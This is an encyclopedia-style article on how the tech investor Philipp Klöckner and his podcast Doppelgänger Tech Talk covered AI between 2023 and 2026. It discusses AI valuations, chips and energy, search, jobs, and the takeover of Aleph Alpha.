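Klöckner gave two long interviews in 2022, both before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and AI was not a listed topic of either. OMKB asked him about the big technology companies, cyber security, cloud computing, e-commerce and whether to sell technology shares. The topics listed for the OMR Podcast interview were grocery delivery, Zalando's takeover of the media company Highsnobiety, sustainability, nuclear power and unpopular opinions. On 8 September 2023, he and Glöckler spent about an hour of a 91-minute episode on AI.

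### AI in the podcast

That hour had three parts, according to the episode notes in *Doppelgänger Tech Talk*. The hosts first spent nearly 22 minutes looking critically at C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses, and its results. They then discussed for about 23 minutes what retailers do and how AI affects it, with Amazon sellers as the example. The last 15 minutes were about what AI means for knowledge workers and the shortage of skilled staff. The notes for all seven episodes from 25 August to 15 September 2023 also link to a page on the podcast's website called "AI by Pip", so the show already associated AI with him personally by then.

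Episode titles are a rough way to follow the subject after that. The table compares the last two episodes of August 2023 and August 2024 with five from August 2025 listed in the directory entry *Doppelgänger Tech Talk*.

| August | Episodes | Titles that name an AI developer or model | Titles with any AI subject, including chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

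Both titles from 2023 mention the chipmaker Nvidia, and one adds CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. By 2024 the titles included OpenAI, the German developer Aleph Alpha and the chip company Cerebras. The one title from 2025 without an obvious AI subject begins with "Chrome-Poker", which probably refers to an offer that week by the AI search company Perplexity to buy Google's browser. Earlier, in June 2021, the title of the fiftieth episode mentioned only Apple's developer conference and a possible Apple car.

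Nine episodes are too few to measure a trend, and the hosts also changed how they wrote titles. In 2023 a title could list eight subjects, but in August 2025 most listed two, which left less room for an AI company. Companies named in a title also do not always get much airtime. The title of the 27 August 2024 episode names OpenAI and Aleph Alpha, but the hosts spent five minutes on the two combined and 11 on the arrest of Telegram's founder.

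The time stamps are a better measure but are also inconclusive. AI and its chips took up about a sixth of the two episodes from August 2023. A year later the share was between a sixth and a third, depending on whether one counts mixed segments, such as one on job cuts at the payments company Klarna. The kind of company the hosts discussed changed more clearly. In August 2023 AI came up mainly through a chipmaker's shares and customers, and a year later the hosts regularly discussed the companies developing AI.

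In spring 2024, episodes covered Anthropic's Claude 3 models and Amazon's investment in the company. On 8 August 2025, the hosts discussed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5. In the episode title, they made fun of a "vibed" chart, a reference to the faulty graphics in OpenAI's presentation, and mentioned a $500 billion valuation.

By 2026 the hosts were following disputes between the developers in some detail. The episode *OpenAIs Rohmargen-Problem*, probably from late February given the show's usual schedule, included 12 minutes on reports that China had "distilled" Claude through 24,000 fake accounts, according to Glöckler and Klöckner's notes. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. In early May they linked to a report that Elon Musk had admitted his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's models, according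 to the Audible page for Doppelgänger Tech Talk.

### The "Beyond the AI Hype" talks

Klöckner also gives a regular talk on the state of AI. Digital X's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes the talk of that name as a lecture series that has summarised developments "for years", but gives no starting date. His keynote "Age of Efficiency", at the IONOS conference on 27 September 2023, may have been a forerunner, since companies usually hope AI will make them more efficient. However, the podcast's advertisement for the keynote did not mention AI.

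By 26 March 2026 he had spoken at data:unplugged, a conference in Münster. Digital X scheduled him for 35 minutes on 14 April to analyse the past few months, explain the current situation and make predictions about the companies and people driving AI. He had a 50-minute slot at the OMR Festival on 6 May. OMR announced that he would explain whether AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) will make all jobs redundant, whether an energy shortage will stop development, and what role Europe can still play.

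OMR promised answers but did not include them in its announcement. The best guide to his thinking that spring is an interview he gave to the e-commerce podcast Kassenzone about the Münster talk. In *AI Updates und Irrtümer mit Pip Klöckner*, the hosts, Graf and Junker De Neui (2026), summarize the discussion of work and energy in general terms and report that he had changed his mind about the technology itself.

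### Language models

According to Graf and Junker De Neui, Klöckner originally thought that large language models might lose importance. These models, which power ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. By March 2026 he recognised how important they were for the future of data processing and for business models. The episode's German title includes "errors" as well as updates, so the hosts treated this as a correction, not just a change of emphasis.

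The summary does not give his reason for having expected language models to matter less. He may have thought that researchers would replace them with another technique. Or he may have expected different companies' models to become so similar that customers would choose by price, in which case most of the profit would go to whoever sold the chips or owned the customer relationship. Distillation makes the second outcome more likely because it lets a latecomer catch up cheaply.

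On the first reading, his correction has held up well, since the leading systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still language models in December 2026. The second reading is harder to judge. In 2026 the German broadcaster DW described Claude and ChatGPT as competing with each other and with similar products from Google and Musk, as one would expect if customers can switch. But a few companies still make the strongest models, so models are not yet interchangeable.

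### Is AI a bubble?

Klöckner has compared the enthusiasm for AI with earlier investment manias. In a mid-January 2026 segment on share tips for 15-year-olds, he said that he and Glöckler are often told they do not understand AI or Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. He replied that it is "die gleiche Scheiße over and over again" (the same shit over and over again). He also told young investors that the earlier they get a bloody nose, the cheaper it is.

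The quotations come from *Replit & Parloa Funding*, an anonymous set of notes to episode 528. The notes credit most other opinions to "the hosts" together, and they contain mistakes. For example, they say British police put Israeli football fans on a no-fly list after Microsoft's Copilot invented a match. Copilot did invent the match, but the fans were barred from a game in Birmingham, not from flying.

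He replied to the critics that people who bought into past manias also told sceptics they did not understand the technology. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the objection, but it cannot show that AI shares are too expensive, because people say the same about technologies that succeed. His reply is also compatible with his change of mind two months later, since investors lost fortunes on internet companies around 2000 and the internet still became as important as its supporters had said.

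In the same episode, the hosts judged two AI companies by comparing their valuations with their revenue. Replit, whose software lets people build programs by describing them, was raising $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion, which was 36 to 45 times its estimated annual revenue of $200–250 million. Parloa, a German company that automates customer service, had tripled its valuation in eight months to $3 billion, or 60 times its annual recurring revenue of about $50 million.

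Parloa's valuation of $3 billion was 60 times its revenue. If the company matures and investors value it at ten times revenue, it will need $300 million in revenue, six times as much as in January 2026, to keep that valuation. The hosts called the price "sportlich" (ambitious) but defended it. They argued that customer service is one of the few areas where AI demonstrably does better than people, because it is faster, always available and often friendlier, and that the system improves with every conversation. They thought Parloa could reach a valuation of $10 billion if this continued, but they set no date, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

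The hosts were warier of OpenAI. In late February they spent 14 minutes on its adjusted revenue target, in an episode whose title also mentioned its "gross margin problem". Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs very little, but an AI company needs computing time for every answer. If a customer pays $20 a month and uses $12 of computing, $8 is left for research, staff and marketing. A customer who pays the same but asks twice as many questions causes a loss. In April an episode title mentioned OpenAI's missed targets. A company can miss an ambitious target and still grow very fast, so the misses do not establish that demand for AI was weak.

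The hosts sometimes went further than their evidence. The hedge fund behind the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had earned 57% for its investors, and they wondered whether it had bet against Nvidia's shares before DeepSeek's own announcement made them crash. The notes present this as speculation and give no evidence of such a trade.

### Chips and electricity

Klöckner's interest in computing capacity goes back at least to August 2023, when the hosts discussed CoreWeave and Nvidia for 17 minutes. In the 2026 Kassenzone interview, he talked about the limits that companies relying on AI were running into. According to Graf and Junker De Neui, the obstacles were hardware construction and increasingly complicated access to energy for data centres.

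A company that has money but no chips has to wait for manufacturers to build more factories. If it gets the chips but lacks electricity, its expensive machines stand idle and lose value as newer ones appear. A shortage of electricity can also last longer than a shortage of chips, because grid connections and power stations can take years to plan and build.

In the January episode, the hosts discussed OpenAI's agreement to pay Cerebras $10 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. Running at full load for a year, that capacity would use about 6.6 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as two million German households. The hosts also spent seven and a half minutes on a deal between President Trump and Microsoft over the electricity costs of data centres, longer than they spent on any single AI company.

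On the question in OMR's announcement, energy did not halt AI development in 2026, and companies released much stronger models during the year. This does not contradict anything Klöckner is known to have said, since the summary of his March interview describes energy as a critical factor, not a barrier that would stop progress. An energy shortage can also make AI more expensive or delay a data centre without stopping research.

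### Search

On 26 July 2024 the hosts made what they called a special episode on search, the field Klöckner had worked in for most of his career. OpenAI had just announced its own search product, SearchGPT, and Glöckler had spoken by phone to Perplexity's chief business officer shortly before. The episode notes include the question of whether Klöckner believed Perplexity had a real chance against Google, but not his answer. The hosts discussed Perplexity for 14 minutes, OpenAI's search for about six, and then OpenAI's losses for almost 18.

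These products change what websites get from search engines. An AI search engine reads several pages and writes an answer from them, so a satisfied user has no reason to click through to the pages. A mention in such an answer may therefore be worth little to a price comparison site.

Websites can respond by blocking crawlers. The July 2024 episode covered Reddit's decision to block Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In August 2025 the hosts discussed a related dispute between Perplexity and Cloudflare. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around such blocks.

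Google can also defend itself by giving products away. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a separate translation product, and Google released translation models that anyone can use. The interpretation in the notes to episode 528 is that Google's strategy is to make translation free as soon as OpenAI tries to earn money from it, and that the German company DeepL is under pressure from both.

### Work

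After discussing knowledge workers in September 2023, the hosts returned to jobs on 30 August 2024 with two examples. Klarna believed it could manage with far fewer employees. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was pleased that the company's AI assistant had cut the time for upgrading a Java application from 50 developer days to a few hours. Both companies had something to gain, since Amazon sells the assistant and Klarna wanted to impress investors before going public. The upgrade also suits AI unusually well because it is repetitive and a developer can test whether the program still works.

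In March 2026 Klöckner encouraged listeners to try AI tools themselves to become more productive, but warned that companies often change more slowly than the technology suggests. He stressed that people should think about where their own knowledge and skills fit in, and treated AI as a tool that supports their work.

This position is more cautious than the question about redundant jobs in OMR's announcement might suggest. If companies adopt AI slowly, an employee who learns to use it early has an advantage for some time, and job losses may appear years after the technology that causes them. The argument is weaker for new companies, which have no old habits to change. A start-up that uses AI from its first day can take customers from a slower competitor, whose employees then lose their jobs even though their employer never automated anything.

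In late February the hosts discussed a darker scenario, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" by Citrini Research, which their episode title links to a crash in the shares of subscription software companies. The episode notes also list several items about harm from AI, including that OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs in a Canadian attacker's chat history but had not told the authorities, and that the Pentagon was working with Google, OpenAI and xAI without guardrails. DW reported that the Pentagon had classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign companies. Covering this news did not commit Klöckner to a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

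### Europe and Aleph Alpha

In September 2024 the podcast discussed an open letter on AI to the European Union. In the letter, which Meta organised, companies and researchers complained of fragmented regulation and asked for consistent rules on using European data to train models. Whether Klöckner agreed with the letter, and how he thinks Europe should regulate AI, can't be inferred from the choice of topic.

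The hosts' opinions of individual European companies are clearer. They were optimistic about Parloa, which applies AI to a specific task, and dismissive of Aleph Alpha, which had once hoped to compete with OpenAI by developing its own models. In August 2024 they spent just over two minutes on its new model, Pharia-1. In January 2026 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, left, and the company was cutting up to 15% of its staff. The hosts considered the brand "tainted" and suggested that closing the company might be smarter than giving it a new direction. They suggested its useful employees could move to the IT business of the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl and has invested in Aleph Alpha. The notes list the end of the Aleph Alpha name as a high-confidence prediction.

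About three months later, on 29 April, the hosts reported that the Canadian developer Cohere was taking over Aleph Alpha and that the Schwarz Group was investing $600 million. They had been right to doubt that Aleph Alpha would survive on its own. But Cohere evidently thought the company was worth buying, and the Schwarz Group put more money into AI instead of absorbing the staff and writing off the rest. The takeover also complicates the question about Europe that Klöckner was due to answer at OMR a week later, because German money was helping a Canadian company take over Germany's best-known attempt at a rival to OpenAI.
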